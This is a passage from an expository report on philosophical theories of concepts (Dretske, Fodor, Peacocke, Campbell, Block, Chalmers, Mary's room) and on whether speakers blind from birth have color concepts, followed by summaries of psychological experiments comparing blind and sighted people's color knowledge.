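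Dretske's remarks on indirect detection also help the blind child's case. A driver can see that he is almost out of gas by looking at the gauge, without seeing into the tank. By the xerox principle, a father's remark that a cup is red can carry the information that it is, provided that he has looked at the cup and wouldn't have called it red if it weren't. A written label can do the same. Dretske's later paper *Epistemology and Information* describes information as something teachers dispense. So a blind child could learn from her father's remarks, or from a color-reading device, and develop a structure that responds to the information that things are red. This goes beyond anything Dretske says about her, but it uses only his principles.

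The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes two objections Fodor raised to the learning period. The first is that learning has no clear end, since children struggle with a word for a long time, sometimes using it correctly and sometimes not. The second concerns how a child would have used the word during that period in situations she didn't meet. Suppose that a child finishes learning "red" on Tuesday and on Wednesday calls a white wall red because a red lamp is shining on it. If she had seen the wall in that light on Monday, she would have called it red then too. So we could say that she learned a concept that applies both to red things and to white walls in red light, and that she was right on Wednesday.

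Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. Dretske can't use the natural reply, that her teacher would have corrected her on Monday. The teacher would have done so because he meant the word to apply only to red things, and Dretske was trying to explain how thoughts come to be about things without assuming that anyone's thoughts already were.

*Teleosemantic* theories solve the problem by appealing to functions. They hold that the content of a state is what it has the function of indicating. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, but in a thermometer its function is to indicate temperature. A broken fuel gauge still has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, so it can be wrong. Dretske's own theory is one of them, since he thinks that concepts acquire their functions through learning. Many others appeal to evolution. As the Stanford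 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, they usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for.

Supporters disagree about the details. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* contrasts Karen Neander's view, which appeals to a state's function of being caused by something, with views that appeal to its function of varying with that thing. Neander's view is about states simpler than concepts, such as those in early vision.

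Critics doubt that natural selection can determine which of several possible contents a brain state has. If rabbits evolved a state that makes them freeze when they see a dog, it might be about dogs or about anything that looks like a dog. Ruth Millikan and Neander answered that the state is about dogs, because dogs eat rabbits and their look-alikes don't. But by that reasoning, it might instead be about predators. An animal that eats red fruit because red fruit is ripe might likewise have a state about redness or about ripeness. It also seems unlikely that evolution shaped each human concept separately, which is a reason to prefer functions that a person acquires by learning. A blind speaker could acquire these too, through lessons that rely on other people's sight.

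### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor wanted to do without functions and learning periods. He noticed that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. On his theory, a concept means red if:

1. it is a law that red things cause thoughts containing the concept;
2. whenever something that isn't red causes such thoughts, it does so only because red things do, and not the other way around;
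3. this dependence holds at the present time, whatever the history.

A white wall under a red lamp makes a sighted man think "That's red" because, in that light, it looks the way red things look. If red things had no tendency to make him think this, the wall wouldn't either. But if he learned to check the lamps first, for example, the wall would no longer make him think it, while red things still would. The wall's link to the thought therefore depends on the link between red things and the thought, and not the reverse, so his concept means red and he is mistaken about the wall.

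The third clause is there because people can learn words in odd ways. A girl might learn "red" by looking at a white screen in red light, next to other screens lit in different colors. Red tomatoes came to affect her concept only because the screen had done so first. But now that she has learned it, tomatoes would make her think of red even if the screen no longer did, so the way she learned the concept doesn't prevent it from meaning red.

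The theory also covers thoughts that aren't mistakes. In *How to Acquire a Concept*, Margolis (1998) gives the example of someone whose thoughts about fur regularly lead to thoughts about cats. Nobody would conclude that her concept of a cat means "cat or thought about fur". Fodor can say that the connection with fur depends on the connection with cats. He can say the same of thoughts of strawberries that lead to thoughts of red.

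The *Stanford Encyclopedia* also describes cases that threaten the second clause. An electrode in the brain might make a woman think of red whether or not red things do. If so, this cause doesn't depend on the link with red things, and the clause fails. Fodor could limit the clause to causes that work through perception and thought, but he would have to define that limit without mentioning meaning. A more general worry is about why the dependence holds. The obvious explanation is that the wall makes people think of red because the concept means red and they take the wall for something red. This explanation relies on meaning, which is what Fodor wanted the dependence to explain. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, no causal theory has a generally accepted way to separate the causes that fix content from the rest.

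A lawful link isn't enough for having a concept, since Brandom's squawking parrot and a simple light sensor both have such a link. Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, says that to have a concept is to be able to think about the things it applies to *as such*. The lawful link explains why a thinker's concept is about red, but it doesn't turn a squawk into a thought. On Fodor's view, though, the parrot wouldn't need to make any particular inference to have the concept. Stainton and Viger (2000) quote his principle that meeting the conditions for having one concept never requires meeting those for another. By that principle, somebody could have the concept of red without the concept of color.

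### Eyes, instruments and other people

Even if a concept of red must be one that red things trigger, a blind person might still have it, since a red shirt can affect her thoughts through a friend's report. People sometimes say these theories imply that the blind have no color concepts, but that conclusion relies on the false premise that red things trigger nothing in a blind person.

Fodor didn't accept the summary. In *Having Concepts*, he describes his opponents as holding that having a concept requires certain abilities, such as sorting red things from others. He says that on their view it would be plausible that a color-blind person can't have the concept of red, though he adds that there may be no fact of the matter. He doesn't mention people blind from birth.

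Fodor rejects the sorting requirement for everyone, because he thinks sorting is no part of having a concept. Nobody can sort all red things correctly in all conditions, so the requirement would have to cover only good examples in favorable conditions. But abilities to recognize good examples don't combine as concepts do. Blue things are easiest to recognize in daylight, and things that fly at night are easiest to recognize at night. A person could be good at recognizing both and very bad at recognizing a night-flying bluebird, even though she could easily think about one. *Informational Atomism versus Inferential Role Semantics in Jerry Fodor's Concepts* (Molder 1999) explains the distinction behind this argument, between what a concept applies to and how anyone finds out that it applies. A blind speaker differs from sighted speakers in how she finds out that something is red.

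But Margolis points out that the laws connecting concepts with things in the world are not basic laws of nature, so each must depend on a mechanism, which he calls a *sustaining mechanism*. For a sighted person's concept of red, this may be mostly the biology of the eye and brain. No one has a similar biological link to protons, but a physicist's training links her concept of a proton to protons by enabling her to infer from an experiment that they are present. Margolis calls this a theory-based mechanism. People who know no physics can use a deference-based mechanism, which means they rely on those who do.

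Margolis compares a concept to a file in which a person keeps her beliefs. For Fodor, the file's label depends on the file's connection to things outside the mind, rather than on the beliefs inside it. It doesn't matter how the connection is maintained, so two people can have the same concept even if their beliefs and the mechanisms that maintain the connection are very different.

The blind speaker with the device meets this requirement. If she holds the device against a red cup, she will think that the cup is red, and if it had been green, she would have thought that it was green. An honest friend with normal color vision can do the same for her. That link goes through his eyes, his voice and her understanding of English, but it is still a link to the color of the cup.

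When the blind woman is alone and has no device, she would still respond to red things if her friend were there, just as a sighted woman in the dark would respond to them if someone turned on the lights. The sighted woman doesn't lose the concept of red when the lights go out. Some theorists may feel that only the sighted woman's disposition is a fact about the woman herself. But a physicist depends on instruments and colleagues, and few people would say that she loses the concept of a proton when she leaves the laboratory.

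One objection is that the theory seems to presuppose content, which it is supposed to explain. To rely on her friend when he says "red", the blind woman has to take him to be talking about red, or at least intend to use the word as he does. Fodor can reply that her understanding of him only maintains the link, and that the content consists in the link itself. This reply is more convincing if some concepts, perhaps including her friend's concept of red, get their content without help from other people.

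Fodor's third clause raises another difficulty. When someone mentions a tomato, the blind woman thinks of red. Suppose red things suddenly stopped affecting what her friends told her. She would still believe that tomatoes are red, and hearing about one would still make her think of red. So the link between hearing about tomatoes and thinking of red doesn't seem to currently depend on the link between red things and her thoughts of red. The same is true of a sighted man. If he lost his sight and all his friends today, he would still think of red tomorrow when he thought of tomatoes. This may be a problem for Fodor's theory, but it gives no reason to treat the blind woman and the sighted man differently.

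Perhaps the more serious worry is that concepts become too easy to acquire. If being ready to rely on other people is enough to have a concept, then someone who has just overheard the word "jadeite" may already have the concept of jadeite. A theorist could accept this and say that the person has the concept but knows almost nothing about jadeite. Or the theorist could add that the person must be able to use the concept in thinking. Most blind speakers would easily meet this requirement for color concepts.

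Dretske's account is stricter than Fodor's because whether someone has a concept depends partly on how it developed. A blind woman whose parents regularly told her the colors of the things she was holding would probably qualify. It is less clear whether she would qualify if she had heard only general statements, such as that grass is green, and had never learned the color of any particular thing. In *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, Horsey (2006) builds on Fodor's theory and describes the development of perceptual detectors as one way people acquire concepts, though he doesn't claim it is the only way.

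To have the concept of a color *experience*, such as seeing red, a person must have thoughts that depend on someone's seeing red, and not just on the presence of red things. A friend can supply this link too, by saying that a white wall looks red to him although he knows that it isn't. If testimony is good enough for the concept of red, it seems good enough for a concept of seeing red, though it would not tell a blind listener what seeing red is like.

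### The surface or the retina

When a man looks at a ripe tomato in daylight, light reflected from its surface produces a pattern of activity in his retinas. This activity leads to a brain state, and he thinks "That's red." If this thought carries the information that the surface is red, it also carries information about his retinas. Why is the thought about the tomato and not about his retinas?

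The white wall in red light makes the problem worse. If the man can see nothing else, his retinas may be in nearly the same state as if he were looking at a red wall in white light. His thought is wrong about the wall, but it would be correct if it were about his retinas. So if a concept is about whatever most reliably causes it, the state of the retina seems a better candidate than the color of the wall. Peter Carruthers uses this problem to argue for inferential-role semantics.

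Asymmetric dependence doesn't obviously help. Suppose, unrealistically, that red surfaces always affect the man through the same retinal pattern. If that pattern stopped making him think of red, red surfaces would stop doing so too. But if red surfaces began to produce a different pattern, the old one could still make him think of red. The link with surfaces therefore depends on the link with the retinal pattern, but not vice versa. His concept would then mean the retinal pattern under Fodor's conditions.

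A red surface produces many patterns of sensory stimulation, depending on the light and on what surrounds it. Breaking the concept's link with any one of these patterns would leave its link with red surfaces in place. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we could also break the link with surfaces and leave the link with each pattern in place. No single link seems to be the one on which all the others depend, so the concept might turn out to have no meaning at all. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory avoids making concepts refer to sensory stimulation, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge his reasoning in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*.

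Teleosemanticists give a simpler reply. An animal has to deal with fruit and predators, and the state of its retinas matters to it only because its retinas help it find such things. So the function of its perceptual states is to indicate things in the world. This seems right, but someone could still ask why indicating the retinal pattern isn't also part of their function, as a means to indicating things in the world.

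In discussing how information can cause beliefs, Dretske also notes that very different sensory inputs often lead to the same belief. These inputs may have no physical property in common, but they carry the same information. The more varied the routes to a concept are, the harder it is to identify its content with a stimulus on any one of them.

The blind speaker may help the causal theorist. She finds out that a cup is red by hearing her friend's voice, reading a label in Braille or using the device. Her friend finds out by looking. His retinas play a part when she relies on him, but not when she uses the device. The only thing all these routes have in common is the red surface. If she and her friend share a concept of red, it is hard to see what else it could be about. But this argument assumes that they share one. A theorist who tries to work out the content of each person's concept separately,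 from the laws that hold for that person alone, can't yet assume that.

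## Accounts that require experience or combine both theories

Children usually learn "red" by looking at red things while somebody says the word, which isn't how anyone learns "Tuesday". Once they know the word, they also use it in many inferences that don't involve looking at anything. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors*, puts several beliefs at the core of our notion of canary yellow. One is that some of the things we take to be clear examples, such as certain canaries, really are that color. Another is that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes explains why we have the visual experience we do. A third concerns the shade's relations to other shades. Johnston also cites Bertrand Russell, who held that a person who sees a color knows it completely, and that learning further truths about it can't improve their knowledge of the color itself.

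Russell's remark is hard to explain by inference alone, because no list of inferences seems equivalent to seeing the color. It is also hard to explain by lawful connections alone why anyone who understands "red" refuses to call a spot both red and green. So some philosophers have included visual experience in the word's role, and others have argued that its content comes from both inference and lawful connections.

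### Peacocke's condition for "red"

Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), identifies each concept by what a thinker must do to possess it. Ludwig (1994), in *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, illustrates this with "and". A thinker has the concept of conjunction if she finds it compelling to infer "p and q" from p together with q, and to infer p and q individually from "p and q". She must find these steps compelling in themselves, not because she has derived them from something else.

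The condition for "red" has two clauses. A thinker has the concept if she has a concept C that she uses as follows:

1. When she sees an object and it appears in a red′ region of her visual field, she is disposed to believe "that is C", provided she takes the conditions to be normal and her eyesight to be working properly. The way the object appears must also be her reason for the belief.
2. When she thinks of an object in some other way, she is disposed to believe that it is C if she takes it to have the physical property, if there is one, that makes objects tend to cause such experiences.

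In *Colour concepts and colour experience*, Peacocke calls red′ (read "red-prime") a *sensational property*, a property of visual experience rather than of objects such as tomatoes. Roughly, a region of someone's visual field is red′ if it is the way such a region normally is when she looks at something red. If Peacocke had instead required the object to look red to the thinker, he might have presupposed the concept he was explaining. Ludwig thinks the most important question about the approach is whether many concepts have possession conditions that avoid this circularity. Peacocke can reply that he uses the word "red" to tell his readers which experiences he means, but the thinker only has to have those experiences.

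The proviso about normal conditions allows for people like John in Sellars's tie shop, who learns not to believe that a tie is green just because it looks green indoors. The requirement about reasons excludes a man who has accurate hunches about colors but ignores how things look. The second clause covers objects out of sight, such as a tomato in a closed refrigerator.

This is still a role-based theory, because it defines the concept by the steps that lead a thinker to beliefs containing it, even though one of those steps starts from an experience. Peacocke then takes the concept to refer to whatever would make these ways of forming beliefs correct. The beliefs in the first clause are generally true only if C refers to red, so nobody who meets the condition could mean green by C.

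A woman blind from birth can do much of what the second clause requires, since she can believe that the shirt in her drawer has whatever physical property gives sighted people a certain kind of experience. But she has no visual field, so nothing ever appears in a red′ region of it. She also seems to lack the disposition in the first clause, which a sighted woman keeps even in the dark. If surgeons gave her sight and showed her a patch of red paint, she would be no better able than Nida-Rümelin's Marianna to say which color it was, so she wouldn't yet be disposed to call it red.

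Peacocke also counts two concepts as different if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. So although his condition implies that the blind woman lacks the ordinary concept of red, she may have another concept of the same color.

### Campbell on knowing what a color word refers to

Peacocke requires visual experience but doesn't make clear why it should matter so much. Ivanov (2016), in *Observational Concepts and Experience*, suspects that the connection between experience and concepts would have to be a brute necessity on Peacocke's view. John Campbell tries to explain the connection. Cassam, in *Tackling Berkeley’s Puzzle*, quotes Campbell's principle that our experience of the world explains our grasp of concepts of physical objects and their observable characteristics.

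Campbell thinks that understanding a word means knowing what it refers to, and that this knowledge causes and justifies how we use the word. He imagines two people on a high observation platform. One talks about "that building" in the distance, while the other is frightened, grips the railing and stares at his own hands. The frightened man can work out descriptions, such as "the building with the gold-domed roof". But in Campbell's view he doesn't understand "that building" until he looks up.

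Campbell has extended this view to colors. A person learns which property "red" refers to by attending to the color of a tomato. The blind speaker is then like the man who never looks up. She has many correct descriptions, such as "the color of ripe tomatoes", but she doesn't know which color they describe.

This depends partly on Campbell's view of perception. In *Can Disjunctivists Explain Our Access to the Sensible World?*, Pautz quotes him as saying that colors are "out there" and that brain processes only reveal the world to us. On this view, when someone sees a tomato, its color is part of her experience. If her experience were only an inner picture caused by the tomato, it would be less clear how it could show her which property of the tomato the word "red" refers to.

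Many philosophers would say that the man on the platform already has the concept his companion is using, although he is in a different state of mind. "That building" is a favorable example for Campbell, because we normally use "that" for things in view. "Red" is more like the name "Vesuvius", which people understand without having seen the volcano.

Ivanov discusses another challenge based on blindsight, a condition in which some people with damage to the visual part of the brain can respond to objects they say they don't see. Suppose a man had a perfected form of this condition and spontaneously formed accurate beliefs about what was in front of him without any visual experience. If he reasoned about these objects as well as anyone, it would be hard to say what his concepts lacked.

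Ivanov agrees with Campbell that experience is necessary, but he objects to Campbell's account of what it contributes. A person can be aware of a color in very odd viewing conditions and learn to recognize it there. Someone who had seen red things only at dusk, for example, might learn to recognize them by their dark, dull look. Ivanov argues that a recognitional concept acquired this way wouldn't be the ordinary one. If attending to an instance of the color is always enough to supply the ordinary concept, Campbell must say that this person has it. If attending is only sometimes enough, he must explain when, and he can't just say that it is enough when it supplies the concept. Ivanov proposes that experience in good conditions puts a person in a position to learn what the color essentially is.

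Cassam doubts that seeing a thing always gives us the concepts that apply to it. Gold has the atomic number 79, but nobody gets the concept of an atomic number by looking at gold. Similarly, he argues, we can't extract the concept of a mind-independent object from experience, even if experience has such objects as parts. The comparison has less force against Campbell's claim about colors, because we can see redness but not atomic numbers. But the ordinary concept of red allows for things that are red in the dark, and it isn't obvious that anyone learns this just by looking.

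### Block's two factors

Campbell's opponents can point out that the blind speaker's word refers to red, whether or not she knows the color as sighted people do. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, separates these matters by dividing meaning into two factors. One is the internal role of a word or concept in reasoning, decision and the steps between sensory input and bodily movement. The other is an external relation between the concept and what it refers to, which a causal theory might explain.

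Block uses two factors because either can vary without the other. The names "Cicero" and "Tully" refer to the same man but can differ in their internal role, as can "table salt" and "sodium chloride". Putnam's Twin Earth example is the reverse case. Twin Earth is a distant planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Suppose that Block and his exact double on Twin Earth both have burning trousers. Each says that he is standing next to "water" and jumps in to put out the fire. They act alike because their thoughts have the same internal role, but those thoughts refer to different liquids.

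The same could happen with a color. Imagine two women blind from birth who are exact duplicates. One lives among people who use "red" for the color of blood. The other lives on a planet where blood and ripe tomatoes are green, grass is red, and sighted people call the color of blood "red". If neither woman has encountered anything that revealed the difference, their concepts have the same internal role. But the first woman's word refers to red and the second's to green. In Block's terms, the internal role determines what the concept would refer to in each environment, and the actual environment determines which of these it refers to.

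The blind speaker can get the external factor through other people. Block says he can refer to Aristotle after overhearing a conversation about him, even if he misunderstood most of it. Fodor remarked that a blind version of Block would share Block's concept of water because both are suitably connected to water. Block replies that the concept's internal role might also be similar in both of them at some abstract level, though he agrees that the shared reference probably matters most.

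Color is a harder case than water, because blind people can feel and taste water. The blind woman's concept of red has the same reference as her neighbor's, but its internal role is only similar, because she can't apply "red" by looking. Similarity is enough for Block, though Fodor and Lepore's objection about measuring it applies here too.

Fodor also accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the assumption that if we take away a meaning's relation to the world, what is left is still a kind of meaning. Block admits that there is such a fallacy, since subtracting being colored from being red doesn't leave a colorless redness. But he thinks it makes little difference whether we call the internal factor a kind of meaning, as long as we need it to explain what people do.

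### Chalmers's division of labor

Block applies both factors to every concept. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, applies different theories to different concepts. He thinks that work on explaining mental content in natural terms stalled in the mid-1990s because philosophers wanted one theory for everything. Causal theories are promising for perception and the concepts closest to it, but seem hopeless for democracy or mathematics. Inferential theories do better with complex concepts, but we could swap the contents of many concepts, such as red and green, without changing the inferences.

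His solution divides concepts into two tiers. A small group of basic concepts gets its content without inferences from other concepts, or at least without relying on them in the ordinary way. The remaining concepts get theirs from inferences that connect them to the basic ones. Having the concept of knowledge, for example, involves being ready to deny that someone knows something if it is false or she doesn't believe it. Because the basic concepts already refer to things in the world, the inferences built on them can't be reinterpreted so freely.

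Chalmers puts color concepts in the basic group. A person's concept of red may get its content from her experience of redness, which she takes at face value when she judges that something is red. One can then use a causal or teleological theory to explain, in fully natural terms, how the experience gets its content. Chalmers doubts that this will work and suspects that we have a direct acquaintance with certain qualities that can't be explained in other terms.

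On this proposal, the blind speaker can't get her concept of red in the basic way. She can still construct a concept from others she has, such as surface, cause and experience. She can also defer to her community and think of red as the color that people around her call "red". Chalmers distinguishes *possessing* a concept, which deference can provide, from *mastering* it. By that distinction, she possesses the concept of red without mastering it.

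### What Mary lacks

Jackson's Mary is a useful test because she knows far more about color than any ordinary speaker, blind or sighted. When she leaves her black-and-white room and sees a tomato, she seems to learn something. Jackson originally concluded that she learns a *fact*, and that it must be a nonphysical one because she already knew every physical fact.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that she gains *abilities*, such as imagining red and recognizing it by sight. Other defenders of physicalism, the view that everything is physical, say that she gains a *concept*, which lets her think of a fact she already knew in a new way. Similarly, someone who knew that Cicero was an orator might learn that Tully, the same man, was one. On this view, nobody can have these *phenomenal concepts* without having had the right experience. In a related proposal, Peter Carruthers describes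 recognitional concepts, which people use to recognize their own experiences.

Umeå University's *Thought and experience*, the plan of a research project on this question, gives several arguments for such concepts. In one, someone shows Mary a red sheet of paper without telling her its color. She forms a new concept, R, for the color she sees. She can reasonably believe that the sheet is R while doubting that it is red, so R must differ from her old concept of red.

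But Mary might be able to settle the doubt. She knows that at dusk red is harder to tell from black than from white, and that the reverse is true of yellow. If the color in front of her looks closer to black, she can infer that it isn't yellow. With a full set of color samples, she could also use the small differences in lightness between the best examples of red and green. The Umeå University plan leaves open whether such facts would be enough to identify red.

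Another argument concludes that Mary must lack a concept because she is worse off than people who have seen colors. But her disadvantage can be described in other ways. Even after studying everything she could, she would be worse at visualizing red, slower to recall facts about how it looks and less skilled at finding red things. There may also be too many facts about how red looks for anyone to learn from lessons. That wouldn't show that there is any one of them she can't *think*.

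A more extreme case is a possible counterexample to the claim that experience is strictly necessary. Suppose surgeons put Mary's brain into exactly the state it would have been in if she had seen colors, without ever showing her any. She could then name colors at first sight. She would seem to have all our color concepts, though a philosopher with a good independent reason to require experience would deny this, so the case alone can't settle whether experience is strictly necessary. The case is compatible with the weaker claim that human beings normally need the experience to acquire the concept, just as they normally need contact with Japanese to speak it.

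Derek Ball argues that there are no phenomenal concepts. Before her release, Mary can discuss with sighted colleagues what it is like to see red, relying on them for the meaning of the words. Suppose she wrongly comes to believe that seeing red is more like seeing green than like seeing orange. When she sees all three colors, she can say that she was mistaken. If she is taking back her old belief, that belief must have contained the concept she uses now, so she had that concept before she saw red.

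Michael Tye once defended phenomenal concepts but gave them up in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009). He came to think that Mary gains knowledge of a *thing* rather than a truth. Someone can know many truths about Venice without knowing Venice, and doesn't need a new concept of the city when they visit it. *Colour and the problem of consciousness* presents a related view, on which the colors themselves explain what it is like to see them. On this view, Mary would become acquainted with a property of tomatoes.

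Defenders of phenomenal concepts can answer Ball by saying that Mary at first had the concept only by relying on other speakers' understanding of it, and mastered it when she saw red. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that she couldn't have the concept at all without the experience. Defenders would then have to show that a change in mastery is enough to explain what she learns.

### Possession, mastery and the blind speaker

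People often have concepts they only partly understand. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, mentions judges who reasoned about expected utility before they had encountered economic theory, and Newton, who had thoughts about mathematical limits although his best attempts to explain the concept were confused. Newton couldn't have relied on experts for his grasp of the concept, because there weren't any. Greenberg tentatively suggests that having a concept is at least partly a matter of being responsible to its standards, even if one isn't disposed to meet them. A blind woman who says that a shirt is red, and withdraws this when a friend tells her it is green, seems to be responsible to the standards for "red".

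The accounts have these implications for her:

| Account | Does she have the concept of red? | Does she have the concept of seeing red? |
|---|---|---|
| Peacocke | No, but she may have another concept of the same color | Only as the experience that red things cause |
| Campbell | No, because she doesn't know which color it is | Only as the experience that red things cause |
| Block | In part: the same reference and a similar role | In part, for the same reason |
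| Chalmers | Yes, without mastery | Yes, but only a relational one |
| Ball and Tye | Yes | Yes, without acquaintance with the experience |
| Greenberg | Yes, perhaps without mastery | Yes, probably without mastery |

Fodor's theory and Simonelli's hyper-inferentialism also give her the concept of red.

The accounts in the table that deny a blind speaker the concept of red deny less than they seem to. If she says that a cup is red and her sighted friend says that it isn't, they disagree, and one of them is wrong. Peacocke can accept this, because their two concepts refer to the same color. He denies only that she thinks of the color in the way her friend does, and most people who grant her the concept would agree with him. The concept of seeing red is a harder case, because what the experience is like seems more central to that concept than how red things look is to the concept of red. It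 is therefore easier to believe that she has only part of the concept of seeing red.

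## Experiments with people born blind

The arguments so far have assumed, for example, that a speaker blind from birth can say which hues are neighbors and believes that ripe tomatoes are red. Psychologists have been testing assumptions like these since the 1970s. Their samples are small, usually 6 to 50 blind people, because few people are totally blind from birth from causes that don't damage the brain.

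### Which colors are alike

In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, Marmor (1978) gave 48 college students a deck of 36 cards, in print or Braille. Each card named two colors, and the deck covered every pair of nine colors: red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and violet. Sixteen of the students had been totally blind since six months of age or earlier, 16 had lost their sight later, at about 15 on average, and 16 were sighted. The students ranked the cards from the most similar pair of colors to the least. Marmor told them to treat two colors as similar if they blend into each other, as white blends through gray into black.

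She then used multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that turns such rankings into a map. The more similar people rank two colors, such as yellow and orange, the closer together their names appear. For the sighted students, the nine names formed a circle in roughly the order of the spectrum, with violet next to red. The map for the early-blind students was also a circle, but gold and yellow had swapped places, as had purple and violet.

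But the circle fitted some of the early-blind students badly. The table shows how much of the variation in each group's rankings the map explained, and how many people it fitted well.

| Group | Variation the map accounted for | Students for whom it accounted for more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 79% | 16 of 16 |
| Late blind | 72% | 15 of 16 |
| Early blind | 44% | 7 of 16 |

The figure was 83% for the early-blind student whose rankings came closest to the group's map, nearly as high as for the best sighted student. It was 8% for the early-blind student whose rankings were furthest from the map. The difficulty of ranking 36 pairs may explain part of this spread. Among both blind and sighted students, those with higher verbal intelligence scores fitted their group's map better.

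Memorizing the order of the rainbow may not explain the blind students' circular map. Five of them said they had thought of the spectrum or something like it, but ten said they hadn't, and the map for those ten was also a circle. When Marmor asked the students how they had learned about colors, they mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress for sighted people. She points out that ordinary English also contains clues. We can call a green "bluish" but not a yellow, because green lies between yellow and blue.

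Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had earlier got a different result from six blind adults, whose rankings formed a warm cluster and a cool cluster, with almost no trace of a circle. Marmor thought six people might be too few to show the range of what blind people know. Shepard and Cooper's later paper, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), still put all the totally blind participants outside the range of people with normal color vision, though some overlapped with the color-blind.

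When the color-blind participants ranked color names, their map was the normal circle, but when they ranked the colors themselves, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green. So they knew that red and green are very different, even though they couldn't see much of the difference. One participant was a rod monochromat, a person whose eyes distinguish light from dark but not one hue from another, and even this person ranked the names roughly normally. This is good evidence that people can learn how hues are related without seeing any hues, although seeing light and dark may have helped.

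A 2018 study by Saysani and colleagues again compared blind and sighted people's color concepts, and later researchers cite it as further evidence that the two groups share much of this knowledge. But some blind people may not think of colors as arranged in a circle. In another scaling study, three dimensions were needed to represent blind adults' judgments, which seemed to follow a metaphor of temperature. Someone who relied mainly on that metaphor would group colors into something like the warm and cool clusters that Shepard and Cooper first found.

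### Learning color words and sorting vegetables

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how blind children learn language, following three of them from about 18 months to the age of five. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues report in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025) that the best known of these children, Kelli, knew by the age of four that color is a property of physical objects and that people can perceive it only with their eyes. She had therefore avoided the mistake of a blind person Locke imagined, who learns that marigolds are yellow and takes yellow to be a texture.

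According to Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025), in *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind children start using color words at around the same age as sighted children, and they understand that objects can have colors but events can't. A child could have this general knowledge about colors without knowing which things are red.

Connolly and colleagues (2007) tested whether blind adults knew the colors of fruits and vegetables and whether they used this knowledge. Most named the colors very accurately, though a few did not. But color did not influence how they sorted fruits and vegetables into groups, whereas it did influence how sighted participants sorted them. Blind and sighted participants made similar judgments about tools.

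In the terms used earlier, the experiment is evidence about the blind participants' conception of a tomato, in which redness is a minor detail. It does not show that their concept of red is defective. A blind cook finds a tomato by its shape, skin and smell, so she has little reason to think of its color first. Similarly, most sighted people know which vegetables grow underground, but they might not use that knowledge when sorting vegetables.

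Judgments about animals follow a similar pattern. Speed and colleagues describe a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. Blind people also disagree among themselves about the colors of animals. They can't safely touch a bear, and people rarely mention in conversation that bears are brown.

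### Yellow bananas and green gems

The most informative study for this report is *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), in which Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and two colleagues tested 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people. According to an earlier report on the project, *Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color*, they wanted to know whether blind people learn only shallow verbal associations, such as the one between "banana" and "yellow", or learn something about why things have the colors they do, which would let them work out answers to new questions.

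Participants first named a common color for each of 54 objects. These included natural objects (such as lemons), artifacts whose color has a purpose (such as stop signs), and artifacts whose color is more or less arbitrary (such as cars).

The researchers measured each group's agreement about an object as the probability that two randomly chosen members had used the same word. If *N* is the total number of answers and *n* is the number of people who gave a particular word, this probability is the sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all the words, divided by *N*(*N* − 1). If ten of 20 people say "yellow" and two people give each of five other words, agreement is (90 + 10)/380, or about .26. If all 20 say "yellow", it is 1.

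Agreement was much lower among the blind participants for all three types of object. Barratt (2021) notes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of them said bananas were yellow, while almost every sighted participant did.

In the second task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely two objects of the same kind were to have the same color. Both groups thought that two lemons or two stop signs probably would and that two cars probably wouldn't. To check whether participants merely thought that natural things are more alike in every way, the researchers also asked how likely two people were to do the same thing with an object. Both groups then showed the reverse pattern, giving high ratings to artifacts like cars and low ones to natural things like leaves.

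When judging familiar objects such as lemons and stop signs, the blind participants might have been repeating things they had heard. So the researchers asked everyone to imagine exploring a remote island whose people had objects unknown to the rest of the world. No participant could have seen or heard about any of them before. The objects included green gems called Enlies, which the islanders used for power, and a yellow device for spraying odorless chemicals in the home. Participants rated how likely it was that the next object of the same kind would be the same color.

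Blind and sighted participants gave almost the same answers about the new objects. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a higher rating were greater for a natural object than for an artifact of arbitrary color, by a factor of about 12 for sighted participants and 11 for blind participants. For familiar objects, the factors were about 74 and 27. The groups were closer on the objects no one had experience with, which makes sense if both reason in the same way and sighted people can also remember the colors of familiar objects.

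Finally, participants explained why particular things have their colors, and coders sorted the explanations by type without knowing which group each came from. About a third of each group's explanations for natural objects amounted to "it just is that way". A similar share mentioned a process, such as photosynthesis in plants. For things like stop signs, about half of each group's explanations cited convention and about a quarter cited visibility. The largest difference Barratt reports was for artifacts of arbitrary color, where 64% of one group's explanations and 44% of the other's cited taste.

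One blind participant believed that polar bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022). The explanation is sensible for an animal in a cold place, and it depends on a true belief that dark surfaces absorb heat. Bedny, quoted in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), concluded that people learn how color works more easily by talking to others than they learn arbitrary facts about which things have which colors. If blind people learned about color by memorizing what they were told, one would expect the reverse.

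But nothing in the island task depended on the gems being green. The sensible answer would have been the same if the researchers had called them red or made up a new color word. The task is therefore a good test of whether someone understands what colors are, but it can't show whether her word "green" is about green.

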